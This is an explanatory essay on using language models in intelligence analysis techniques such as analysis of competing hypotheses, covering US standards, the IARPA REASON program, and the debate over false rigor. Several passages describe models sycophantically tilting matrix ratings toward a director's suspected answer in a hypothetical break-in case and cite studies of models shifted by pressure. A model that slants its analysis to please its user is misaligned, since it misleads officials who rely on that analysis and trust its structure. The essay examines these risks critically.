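# Language models in structured analytic techniques: better analysis or false rigor

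## Structured analytic techniques and the work given to language models

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. Intelligence analysts are their main users, but cyber-security teams also use them. In a typical technique, the analyst lists several explanations for an event and the available evidence, then records in a table how each piece of evidence bears on each explanation. Since 2023, some analysts and researchers have given parts of this work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can fill in the table in seconds, but people disagree about whether the result is better analysis or only looks like it.

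Intelligence analysts mostly produce judgments. They usually write short assessments for officials who have a decision to make, on questions such as whether a government will retaliate for an air strike or who is behind a computer intrusion. The evidence is incomplete, and the other side may be hiding or faking some of it, so an assessment has to state a conclusion, how likely the analyst thinks it is, and what that judgment is based on.

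### Why the techniques spread

*A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's manual of structured analytic techniques, starts with what it calls the "mind-set" challenge. Analysts interpret new reports through expectations they already hold, and experts with a record of success may be more prone to this than novices. As evidence, it lists assumptions that went unchallenged until events proved them wrong: that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that Arab states could not coordinate a surprise attack in 1973, that India would not test a nuclear weapon in 1998, and that Iraq was still running weapons programs in 2003.

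The intelligence failure over Iraq and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made the quality of analysis, until then a concern of specialists, a matter of law. Post-mortems on the attacks focused mostly on how the CIA and the FBI worked together, but RAND, a research organization that interviewed analysts across the US agencies, held that analysis was central as well. The analytic failure was plain in the case of Iraq, which did not have the weapons of mass destruction that the agencies had assessed it had. The U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* put a Director of National Intelligence over the agencies, which together make up the Intelligence Community. Section 1017 of the act required the new Director to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their own conclusions where appropriate. Section 1019 called for finished reports to be reviewed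 regularly by someone who had not helped produce them, including checks on whether the reports separate evidence from assumption and include alternatives.

SATs were a ready-made way to meet those demands. Their use grew after the Iraq failure, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce that drew on interviews from 2014. The Defense Intelligence Agency was training every new analyst in four of the techniques, using its own manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). Almost everywhere, Artner and colleagues heard analysts complain that the techniques take too long, especially when a report is due the same day. Whether the techniques work even when analysts have time is also disputed, since few trials with human analysts exist.

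### The eight steps of ACH

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is among the most common structured analytic techniques. Analysts use a matrix to rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, invented the technique. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, and its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the procedure in eight steps.

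He meant it to correct a habit. He thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, find plenty, and stop, without noticing that most of that evidence would also fit other answers.

A hypothetical case illustrates the steps. A government has moved armored brigades to a neighbor's border, and an analyst has to judge what the government intends.

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses, preferably with a group of colleagues who see things differently, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. In this example, the government is either preparing an attack (H1) or holding an exercise (H2). A real case would have more hypotheses, though Heuer warned that the list gets unmanageable above seven. He also insisted that analysts reject only disproved hypotheses, which have positive evidence against them, and keep unproven ones, which merely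 have no evidence for them. A well-run deception leaves little evidence, so an analyst who drops that hypothesis for lack of evidence is helping the deception succeed.

In step 2, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer used "evidence" broadly to include the analyst's own assumptions about how the other government behaves, as well as expected events that haven't happened.

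In step 3, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then works one row at a time, judging how well that item of evidence fits each hypothesis. Heuer let analysts choose the notation and used pluses, minuses and a double minus in his own example. A numerical version runs from −2 (strongly inconsistent with the hypothesis) through 0 (neutral or irrelevant) to +2 (strongly consistent).

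| Evidence | H1: attack | H2: exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Armored brigades have moved to the border | +2 | +2 |
| Field hospitals have taken delivery of fresh blood | +2 | −2 |
| The army has not called up its reservists | −1 | +2 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−1** | **−2** |

Analysts work along the rows to see diagnosticity, which is how well an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer used the example of a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but hardly which illness it is. The brigades' movement is similarly unhelpful, because they had to move for either an attack or an exercise. The blood separates the two hypotheses better, because an army has little reason to ship it for an exercise.

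Heuer allowed a more exact version, in which the analyst replaces each mark with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the probability for the blood is 80 percent under H1 and 10 percent under H2, the blood favors attack by eight to one. If the probability for the brigades is 90 percent under both hypotheses, the ratio is one, and even an alarming satellite photograph of them does not help the analyst choose between the two.

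In step 4, the analyst refines the matrix by rewording, merging or adding hypotheses and moving items without diagnostic value to a separate list. The row about the brigades can move to that list. Removing a row of identical ratings never alters the ranking, since it changes every hypothesis's score by the same amount.

The analyst does not read down the columns until step 5, and then looks mainly at the minuses. The inconsistency score is the sum of a hypothesis's negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the score closest to zero ranks first. H1 (attack) has one negative rating, of −1, and H2 (exercise) has one of −2, so attack ranks ahead of exercise. The positive ratings total +4 for each hypothesis and are not counted. Heuer sets them aside because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas evidence that clearly contradicts one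 is hard to find and worth more.

He called the resulting order a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He held that an analyst who disagrees with the matrix has left out an important factor and should add it. This is sensible advice for someone thinking honestly, but a person with a favorite answer can keep adding factors until the matrix supports it.

Step 6 tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items. In the invented case it depends on one cell, which records one person's reading of the evidence. If it turns out that this army always ships blood for large exercises, the same evidence is rated 0 instead of −2 under H2, H2's score rises to 0, and exercise overtakes attack.

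In step 7, the analyst writes the report, which should give the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and explain why the analyst rejected the less likely ones. In step 8, the analyst lists developments that would show events taking a different course, such as a call-up of reservists in this case. Committing to these milestones in advance makes it harder to explain them away later.

Heuer claimed that ACH guarantees "an appropriate process of analysis," though he did not promise right answers. He also claimed that it leaves an audit trail, so people who disagree can find the matrix cell they disagree about.

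### Scenarios, assumptions and dissent

Other SATs are looser than ACH, and a few of them come up as often in work with language models.

Scenario scoring starts from several possible futures instead of several explanations. The *Red Team Handbook* from the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) teaches a version in which a group picks the two most important uncertainties, crosses them to get four scenarios, and lists the observable signposts that would point to each. The analyst reviews the lists periodically and ranks the scenarios by how many of their signposts have appeared.

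In a key assumptions check, the analyst writes out every premise behind a judgment, challenges each one, and keeps only those that must be true for the judgment to stand. *A Tradecraft Primer* uses the example of the 2002 Washington sniper case, in which such a check might have kept investigators from narrowing the suspect profile too early.

In a premortem, the group imagines a future in which its judgment has proved badly wrong, and each member explains how that happened. The exercise gives people permission to voice doubts they would keep to themselves if they were only asked for objections.

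In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to build the best possible case against a view that everyone else holds. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* traces the practice to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Analytic red-teaming is the broadest of these. A person or group not involved in the original analysis challenges its assumptions, looks for what it missed and develops alternatives, sometimes by reasoning as the adversary would. This differs from red-teaming in computing, which means attacking a network or an AI model to find its weaknesses.

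### What a finished product has to show

The 2004 act called for standards as well as reviews, and the agencies responded with Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in 2007. The later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also requires every product to meet nine "tradecraft" standards. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) lists the one-word names analysts use for these nine standards.

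| Standard | What an analytic product has to do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgments |
| Distinguishing | Keep the underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses |
| Relevance | Address what matters to the customer, and the implications |
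| Logic | Argue clearly, with the main message up front and contrary information acknowledged |
| Consistency | Explain how its judgments continue or change earlier ones |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, without dodging hard ones |
| Visual | Use tables, charts or images where they make the point better than text |

The rules define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. They also forbid writers to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is.

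Reviewers grade a sample of each agency's products on a four-point scale for each standard. Bishop reports that scores have risen steadily, and that even many critics think the standards are better than what came before. But most of the nine standards cover features a reader can see on the page, such as a stated assumption or a paragraph on alternatives. Accuracy is the exception, and Artner and colleagues found that the evaluation programs did not try to assess it. This matters a lot when a language model does the writing, because the visible features are the easiest part for such a model to produce.

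### Where a model can enter

Every analysis has a director, the person who sets the question. This may be a manager tasking an analyst or an analyst prompting a language model. A director can ask a model to word the question and to take on work at nearly any later point in the analysis.

The wording of a question matters. "Why is the government preparing to attack?" and "What explains the movement of these brigades?" are about the same facts, but the first presupposes that the brigades are moving in preparation for an attack. Framing is wording or context that signals a preferred answer without adding evidence.

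Next, the model can list the hypotheses, which determines the conclusions the matrix can support. It can select evidence from documents the director supplies or from what it learned in training. It can also rate the cells, and a single rating determined the outcome in the border case. In scenario work, it can judge which signposts have appeared and score the futures accordingly. It can argue the opposing case as devil's advocate or red team. Finally, it can write up the analysis, using ICD 203's probability terms where required.

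Sycophancy, anchoring and inconsistency between raters could all affect this work. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. A model that picks up the director's suspicion of an attack might rate the missing reservists as 0 instead of −1. Anchoring occurs when the first number or answer seen pulls later judgments toward it. It affects people as well as models, so an analyst's work might stay close to a model's first draft even after careful editing. Inter-rater reliability measures how closely independent raters agree when they score the same items. If two analysts fill in the same matrix separately and put −2 and 0 in the same cell, the column's score depends more on who did the rating than on the evidence. Close agreement would ease that concern, though two raters can share a mistake.

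One of the first public attempts to use a language model for ACH appeared on the website Lawfare in June 2023. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. They also gave it a summary of the context, because its training data stopped in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. The model produced three hypotheses (Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, will fight a conventional war only, or will use the weapons only as a bargaining tool), a list of arguments, a filled-in matrix, a conclusion and some milestones to watch. It rated the bargaining tool hypothesis most likely.

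Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft, useful as a place to start. That seems fair, though perhaps a little generous to the hypotheses. Two of them overlap, because a Russia that only threatens to use nuclear weapons is still fighting a purely conventional war. Most battlefield evidence would therefore fit both, and Heuer's step 4 is meant to catch such pairs. People chose the question, the procedure and the background facts. Coulthart and colleagues noted that the context they supplied influenced the model's hypotheses and arguments, but they did not vary that context to see how much.

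They also asked the model to play devil's advocate on the Iran section of the US agencies' 2023 threat assessment and to check it against ICD 203. The model called the passage on cyber operations vague, and suggested a clearer timeline for a possible nuclear weapon and a comparison with North Korea's cyber capabilities. An editor might welcome these comments, but a devil's advocate's job is to make the case that the assessment is wrong, and none of the comments did that.

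Two years later, Scott Roberts, who teaches cyber security at Utah State University, had turned the procedure into software, with a small application for each of three techniques. *LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025), his talk to a cyber-security conference, began with the complaint analysts had been making for a decade that SATs are hard to learn, work best in teams and take too long. The simplest application was for starbursting, a form of brainstorming that produces questions instead of answers. Given a ransomware attack on a hospital, it returned lists of who, what, when, where and why questions, most of which would apply to a ransomware attack on any target.

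Roberts's ACH tool gave more of the work to a language model than the Lawfare exercise did. The user typed in a question, which in the test case was who had planted the XZ backdoor, a hidden means of access in a widely used piece of open-source software. In his outline, a first call to the model generated the hypotheses, a second set of calls generated evidence for and against each one, and a third set scored the hypotheses on that evidence. A person then reviewed the resulting spreadsheet.

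The third tool ran a key assumptions check on a report about North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities. It wrote that the document "assumes" such workers are involved in hacking and ransomware, and that it assumes they use front companies to get into Western businesses. These lines read like the report's findings. An assumption, as ICD 203 uses the word, is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, such as a belief that a particular set of accounts belongs to the same people. At least that part of the list therefore fails as a key assumptions check.

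Models have improved a great deal since both trials, and a current one would probably avoid these slips. Roberts did not present his tools as replacements for analysts. His test was whether a system beats the best human available, which is reasonable when an analyst has only an hour and no team.

A better model doesn't solve the harder problem, which is that analysts don't have to work through the hypotheses themselves when software fills in the ACH matrix. Heuer attributed much of the value of ACH to its effect on the analyst. Filling in the matrix forces analysts to spend time on hypotheses they thought unlikely, and they often discover that a judgment rests on two or three facts instead of the thirty that seemed to support it. Artner and colleagues made the related point that SATs are unlikely to help once they turn into box-checking.

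The structure may still help when the same model fills in every part of it. Rating every cell could push the model past its first answer, much as it is supposed to push a person, and the matrix gives the director specific ratings to dispute. Or a slant in the wording of the question could carry through the hypotheses, evidence and ratings into the final score. That would be false rigor, because the method would look careful but would not have constrained the conclusion. The positions on language models in this work differ on which of these happens.

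## The view that language models make structured analysis better

People who favor using language models in structured analysis start by noting that most analysts skip structured analytic techniques (SATs). In 2023 the US government asked companies and universities to propose software that would comment on analysts' draft reports. It explained in the call, which HSToday published, that many SATs take a lot of extra time and "are therefore not widely used." Steven Rieber, who ran the program, had already heard this complaint while training analysts. He told DefenseScoop, in *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, that he wanted methods that require much less of people who are already busy.

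An ACH matrix with seven hypotheses and thirty items of evidence has 210 cells. Filling it in at a minute per cell takes three and a half hours, with no time to look anything up. The team needs that long again if it wants a second person to fill in the matrix independently, or wants to see whether rewording the question changes the ratings. A model can fill in the same matrix ten times in minutes, so the team can run checks that few analysts with a same-day deadline would attempt.

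### Longer lists and a record to inspect

Supporters also expect a model to suggest more hypotheses than an analyst would alone. *From Laboratories to Language Models*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even the best analyst cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Heuer recommended bringing in colleagues who see the problem differently, but an analyst working late on a short deadline may not have any. A model is available at any hour, and its training covers far more history than a small team has read. However, more hypotheses can lengthen the matrix without adding breadth if they are variations on the same idea. In the Lawfare trial, two of the three hypotheses overlapped.

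The most interesting part of the Georgetown article is about why officials should trust an assessment. They can't rerun history to test it and rarely have time to go through the evidence. Readers of experimental science don't need to repeat every experiment, because researchers who know that someone could audit the procedure have a reason to follow it. ICD 203 gives readers less assurance, since it's hard to prove that an analyst failed to consider "plausible" alternatives. The article suggests a more enforceable rule, under which analysts would submit their arguments to a named model and print its objections in an appendix. If the model repeatedly raised a strong rebuttal that the analyst had ignored, readers could treat the omission as negligence.

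An analyst could get around such a rule by rewording the prompt until the output no longer included the awkward objection, then printing only the last run. To prevent this, an agency would have to keep the prompt fixed and save every run, which is still easier than auditing a person's unwritten reasoning.

Developers are building software for this kind of inspection. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims and evidence from a set of documents and links each one to its source. People and the model then edit the same map of the argument. The model has to return pieces of that map, such as a new claim or related evidence, instead of free text. A reviewer can therefore trace a disputed claim to its source document, which is much harder with a chatbot's essay.

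### REASON: comments on a draft

The program Rieber ran, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), is the largest public attempt to build such help for US analysts. It belongs to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research arm. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the program's public page, analysts have trouble finding all the relevant evidence in a growing mass of conflicting reports and reasoning well when the evidence is uncertain.

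IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the problem with the case of an informant code-named Curveball. Virtually all of the agencies' information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from him, and he had made it up. The example only partly suits the tool. Software could have pointed an analyst to doubts about Curveball in the files. But people also discounted contrary evidence they had and failed to pass on evidence of the fabrication to policymakers, and a better search would not have fixed either failure.

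An analyst using REASON would press a button and get comments on a draft. IARPA asked bidders to build software for three tasks:

- find relevant evidence, for or against, that the draft leaves out;
- find strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning;
- turn these findings into comments that help the analyst improve the argument.

Rieber described an analyst who learns about a report this way and lowers the draft's stated confidence because the report contradicts the main claim.

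IARPA compared the software to a grammar checker. It would not do the analysis or write the report, and analysts could ignore its comments. Shortly before a meeting for bidders in January 2023, Rieber gave two reasons for this limit. First, software that wrote whole reports would have to be almost perfect, because national security officials would act on its mistakes. Second, the text generators of the time made glaring errors. The second reason is much weaker now. The first depends on how much risk is acceptable. Near-perfection is a higher standard than Roberts's test of beating the best human available, and human analysts, who were badly wrong about Iraq, have not met it.

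The call for proposals allowed for comments that come from running SATs automatically. The software might fill in an ACH matrix in the background and show the analyst only the two or three points that mattered. That would save the most time, but the analyst would skip the work that Heuer thought changed people's minds, and a reviewer could not inspect the matrix if the software didn't show it.

### How IARPA planned to test it

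IARPA described the tests in written answers to bidders in 2023. In each round, every system would get about 25 problems per task. For the evidence task, a system would read a draft report and return up to eight additional items, in order of importance, from a fixed collection of documents. The collection would include at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets.

The score for that list would depend on the items' relevance and order, with a discount for items that repeat one another. IARPA planned to use a variant of normalized discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure from search engine research, and left the exact formula to a later test plan. In a common version of the measure, an item in position *k* earns its relevance divided by log₂(*k* + 1), so it counts in full in first place, half as much in third and a third as much in seventh. The testers then divide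 the total by the score of the best possible list, so a perfect answer gets 1. IARPA planned to assemble that best list from its testers' own search and the competing systems' results, so an important document that everyone missed would not lower anyone's score.

The more valuable test of whether the software improved analysis was a "final exam" planned for each of the program's two phases. People would write reports individually, with the software running inside a word processor. Raters would score the reports on six of the ICD 203 standards (sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy). Including accuracy was ambitious, since the agencies' own evaluation programs had not tried to assess it. One bidder doubted there would be enough reports to show a difference between writers with the software and a control group without it. IARPA left that concern to be addressed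 in the test plan.

IARPA also told bidders that a system had to distinguish well-reasoned writing from writing that is merely polished or persuasive. A program built to help analysts thus treated something close to false rigor as a technical problem from the start.

No results from REASON appear to be public as of December 2026. IARPA took proposals until May 8, 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA*, and Rieber planned phases of 24 and 18 months. If the work began that autumn, the second phase would end in spring 2027, but the first exam should have taken place by about the end of 2025. IARPA planned to run some of the tests on classified data, so the lack of public results doesn't mean that the software failed. Supporters still lack the comparison that would help them most.

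### The 2024 forecast and present use

Other supporters expected models to do much more than comment. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) held workshops in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), their joint report, forecast that within three years language models would probably be far better than existing ones and "deliver well-reasoned assessments at scale and at speed." Models would first take over routine work, such as translation and charts, and would eventually apply analytic tradecraft to policymakers' questions.

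The report's argument about evidence resembles IARPA's. A typical assessment rests on a few strong pieces of evidence, and an analyst who gathers and weighs them by hand can easily miss the one that contradicts the main point. A model that can take in far more text at once should miss less.

When the report came out, many managers had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarizing documents. SCSP and ASPI agreed that the managers' concerns were well founded for the moment, but urged them to plan for what models would do in three to five years. They also suggested automating steps where several people repeat the same work, such as reviewing finished analysis. Some of that repetition is deliberate, because the 2004 act called for reviewers who had not helped write the analysis. An agency that used one model for both drafting and review would lose some of that independence.

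The forecast about the models has held up well, since those of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024. Agencies' publicly reported uses of them are more modest. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarizes open-source material and lets analysts ask about it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster," according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). These uses mostly involve finding and condensing information, which SCSP and ASPI expected models to take on early. There is much less public evidence of agencies using models to weigh hypotheses, though classified practice may be ahead of what they disclose.

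### Arguments for changing the whole process

Two 2026 articles in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* look beyond individual techniques. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, argues that generative AI adds to the pressure on agencies to change their processes radically to meet their customers' demands. He describes six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence, proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they notice.

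That is a serious reason to move quickly, but it isn't evidence that the resulting analysis is better. An agency could keep its customers by answering faster and still be wrong more often.

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they hand over both the sensing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. On this view, giving part of the sense-making to a model is less of a break with the past than it first appears, because officials already depend on work they cannot redo. The difference is that an official can question an analyst and hold that person responsible. When a model has done the rating, the analyst needs a good record of how it was done to answer the official's questions.

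Others object to the order in which agencies work. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* criticizes plans that use AI only to speed up the traditional sequence from collection to dissemination, which became popular just after the Second World War, when information was scarce. Dropping that sequence could allow SATs to be updated continuously. An analyst who finishes an ACH matrix on Monday seldom has time to redo it when three new reports arrive on Thursday. A model could rerate the matrix after every report and check for the milestones that Heuer wanted analysts to list in step 8.

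### What the case depends on

All of these benefits require the model's ratings to follow the evidence. In the border example, the model should rate the blood shipment −2 under "exercise" whether or not the director's prompt mentioned an attack. Rerunning the matrix offers little protection against this bias, because a model that leans toward the director's wording can do so ten times in a row, and the agreement would look reassuring.

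The structure also has to make the analysis more accurate, or the model only makes a useless procedure easier. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 finished intelligence products and found that the minority with explicit SATs covered a wider range of outcomes. That supports the argument from breadth, but a wider range can still leave out the right answer or give it too little weight. They also found that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques improved analysis. GSSR proposes testing this on models by comparing their forecasts with and without ACH, an experiment researchers could run thousands of times. It compares this to testing on mice, and as with mice, a technique that helps a model might not help a person.

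The last requirement is that a person can spot errors in the record. An analyst who checks all 210 cells loses most of the time saved, while one who checks 21 at random has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular mistake. Supporters reasonably reply that software can work out which ratings would change the ranking if they were wrong, and the analyst can check those. In the border example, that means starting with the blood shipment. But this only helps with mistakes in the matrix, and doesn't reveal hypotheses that the model never listed.

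People also have to keep checking. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a trial of software that drafts situation reports with sources. The participants, who included ten intelligence analysts, examined its sources and claims closely at first but less closely as they came to trust it, so a mistake in a later report would have received less scrutiny.

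## The view that language models pass off the director's framing as rigor

Critics of language models in structured analysis think the problem starts with the director's question. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argues in *Studies in Intelligence* (2026) that generative AI has moved "upstream" of the analysis, where it affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider. A human colleague can also influence these choices, but a model works from the prompt, so its output may repeat the director's framing. Critics fear that the finished report will then look as if its conclusions came from the evidence.

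### From the question to the finished report

In a hypothetical example, someone has broken into the network of a small company that makes parts for the defense ministry. The director suspects a foreign intelligence service and asks a model to use ACH to assess whether the break-in was state-sponsored.

The model first lists the hypotheses, and because the question is about state sponsorship, these are a foreign service and, as the obvious contrast, a criminal gang. If the question had been "Who broke in, and why?", the model might also have listed a dismissed employee or a group of activists.

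The model then gathers evidence on those two hypotheses, for instance by comparing the malware with tools that state groups and gangs have used. Neither hypothesis gives it a reason to check whether a former employee's password still worked.

The model then rates the evidence. ACH has no rule for choosing between −1 and −2, so the model has to judge, and the director's suspicion is still in the prompt when it does. Adding up the ratings is the only exact step, and the sum is exact even if the ratings are unfair.

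The same suspicion can also arise when the model writes the report. ICD 203 calls for a probability term such as "likely," but a one-point lead in an ACH matrix doesn't correspond to any percentage, so the model has to get the term from somewhere else. Whatever it picks will probably read well. Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, drafted an article with a model's help for the same issue of *Studies in Intelligence*. He found that its drafts made everything sound slightly more complete than it was, and warned that orderly, confident paragraphs are easy to mistake for judgment.

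Each step takes the one before as given. Software like Roberts's ACH tool works exactly this way, and the person who reviews the spreadsheet sees it only after the model has settled the list. The reader gets a matrix, a ranking and a paragraph on the alternative, the same things an analysis with no slant would provide.

Directors may also be able to shape the result through numerical weights. The Cipher Brief published a proposal to replace the intelligence cycle with a process in which analysts would define the weights that models assign to real-world events. An opinion expressed as a weight looks more neutral than one expressed in a sentence, although a reviewer can at least find the weight and question it.

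### Two cells out of twelve

Suppose that a careful rater, with no favorite, would fill in the matrix for the break-in like this:

| Evidence | H1: foreign service | H2: criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The intruders left the design files alone | −1 | −1 |
| 2. They made basic mistakes in covering their tracks | −1 | 0 |
| 3. They announced the break-in online the same day | −2 | −1 |
| 4. The company is too small to pay a large ransom | 0 | −1 |
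| 5. The break-in happened on a public holiday | 0 | 0 |
| 6. The company supplies the defense ministry | +1 | 0 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−4** | **−3** |

The +1 in row six doesn't count, because ACH ignores support. The criminal gang leads by one point.

Now suppose that the director's suspicion leads the model to soften two of its ratings for H1. In row two, it changes −1 to 0 on the grounds that intelligence services sometimes hire careless contractors. In row three, it changes −2 to −1 on the grounds that a service might publicize a break-in to embarrass the ministry. H1 now totals −2 and leads. The model has changed only two of the twelve ratings, each by the smallest step the scale allows, and a reviewer who questioned either change would get a sensible answer.

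The unfairness is visible only when someone compares the columns. It is just as easy to explain away the evidence against the gang. Criminals might announce a break-in to frighten the victim into paying, and some gangs do attack small firms. If those two explanations raise H2's ratings in rows three and four to 0, H2 totals −1 and leads again.

Heuer's step 4 then makes the softening harder to find. The second row now reads 0 and 0, and the third reads −1 and −1, so neither separates the hypotheses. An analyst who follows the procedure correctly will move both, along with rows one and five, to the list of items without diagnostic value. Only rows four and six remain, with scores of 0 for the foreign service and −1 for the gang. The matrix no longer includes the strongest evidence against the director's preferred hypothesis.

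Larger matrices do not prevent this. With thirty items of evidence, shifting one in every fifteen cells in the favorite's column by one step changes its score by the same two points. Random errors in a long column tend to cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up.

The ranking can also change without anyone altering a rating. Row three of the original matrix counts against both hypotheses, so someone could plausibly discard it as undiagnostic, on the grounds that neither spies nor thieves usually advertise. But the row counts more against H1, and without it the two hypotheses tie at −2.

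Leaving out a rival hypothesis is even simpler. If the director had asked which foreign service was responsible, the model could have listed three governments and rated each fairly, and the gang would not have appeared in the matrix. Even the matrix above leaves out activists who oppose the arms trade. They would want publicity, might well be careless, and may have no use for the design files. None of the six rows counts against them, so they would score 0 and beat both listed hypotheses. A reviewer who checks only the existing cells will not find this omission, but an attentive reader might take the third row as a hint, since evidence that fits none of the hypotheses well often means that one is missing.

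### Three claims that need different evidence

The view that language models produce false rigor combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the director's framing shapes the model's analysis, the structure hides that influence, and readers trust the analysis more because it is structured.

To show that framing changes a model's answers, researchers would give the model the same evidence under wordings that favor different answers, and repeat this often enough to distinguish the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily shifted by pressure toward a particular conclusion. Buying the most capable model may therefore not solve the problem.

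To test the claim that a matrix hides slant, researchers could plant a known slant in an analysis, give some reviewers a matrix and others an essay with the same content, and count how many in each group find it. No published trial seems to have done this. The result isn't obvious, because a matrix, unlike an essay, exposes every rating to challenge. In the break-in case, the matrix would probably help a reviewer notice the softened ratings but not the absence of the activists.

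People can produce opaque structured work without any software. Artner and colleagues found that some intelligence products built on structured analytic techniques did not make their key assumptions and logic transparent. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that tradecraft can become "performative," a bureaucratic exercise cut off from the mission. A model would make that exercise much easier.

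To test the claim about trust, researchers would need to show readers the same conclusion and evidence with and without a matrix. Some of the conclusions would need to be wrong so that researchers could tell misplaced trust from deserved trust.

### Do readers trust a structured answer more?

No experiment of that kind with an ACH matrix appears to be public. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who saw a model's answer with or without its reasoning.

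Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that weighted personality fit most heavily determined who should be hired. A language model made recommendations from education and experience alone. Participants made a choice, saw the recommendation and then made a final choice. They earned a small payment for each correct answer. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, and the third saw the recommendation with an extensive version.

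In the first twenty rounds, participants had only the information the model had. In the next twenty, they also saw the personality scores, and Chen and colleagues told them the model did not have these. Participants therefore had good reason to overrule the model. Those who saw no reasoning agreed with it 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw extensive reasoning.

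The extra agreement came with a smaller gain from the personality scores, which raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning but by only 15.0 points among those who saw the extensive version. Some of that gap may be because the reasoning had already modestly improved people's accuracy in the earlier rounds.

The result is worrying because an analyst who has read a report that the model hasn't seen is in much the same position as these participants. The effect is only about four points, though. The participants also saw the reasoning in ordinary prose, so the experiment shows that visible reasoning increases agreement, but not that a table increases it more than a paragraph does. The extensive version, which reached its recommendation by three routes, was about as persuasive as the brief one, which used a single route. If that carries over to ACH, a matrix with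 210 cells may be no more persuasive than a small one. Trained analysts could also be harder to sway than people recruited online, or easier if the model uses their professional jargon.

How the model presents its reasons may also matter. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions with neutral ones and with none. Explanations seemed to make people rely more on the AI, but this reliance rose at least as much for its wrong predictions as for its right ones, so people were no more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive.

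People do keep some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct AI suggestion 48 percent of the time, while those whose first answer was right switched to a wrong suggestion 34 percent of the time. An ability this limited would be a poor safeguard for a national security assessment.

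A matrix is also supposed to lead readers back to the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the AI's explanations more. The direction of cause is unclear, because people who check may lose trust over what they find. One participant said the distrust came first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in military operations centers, because people who hear it stop evaluating the target and only confirm that the system has done so.

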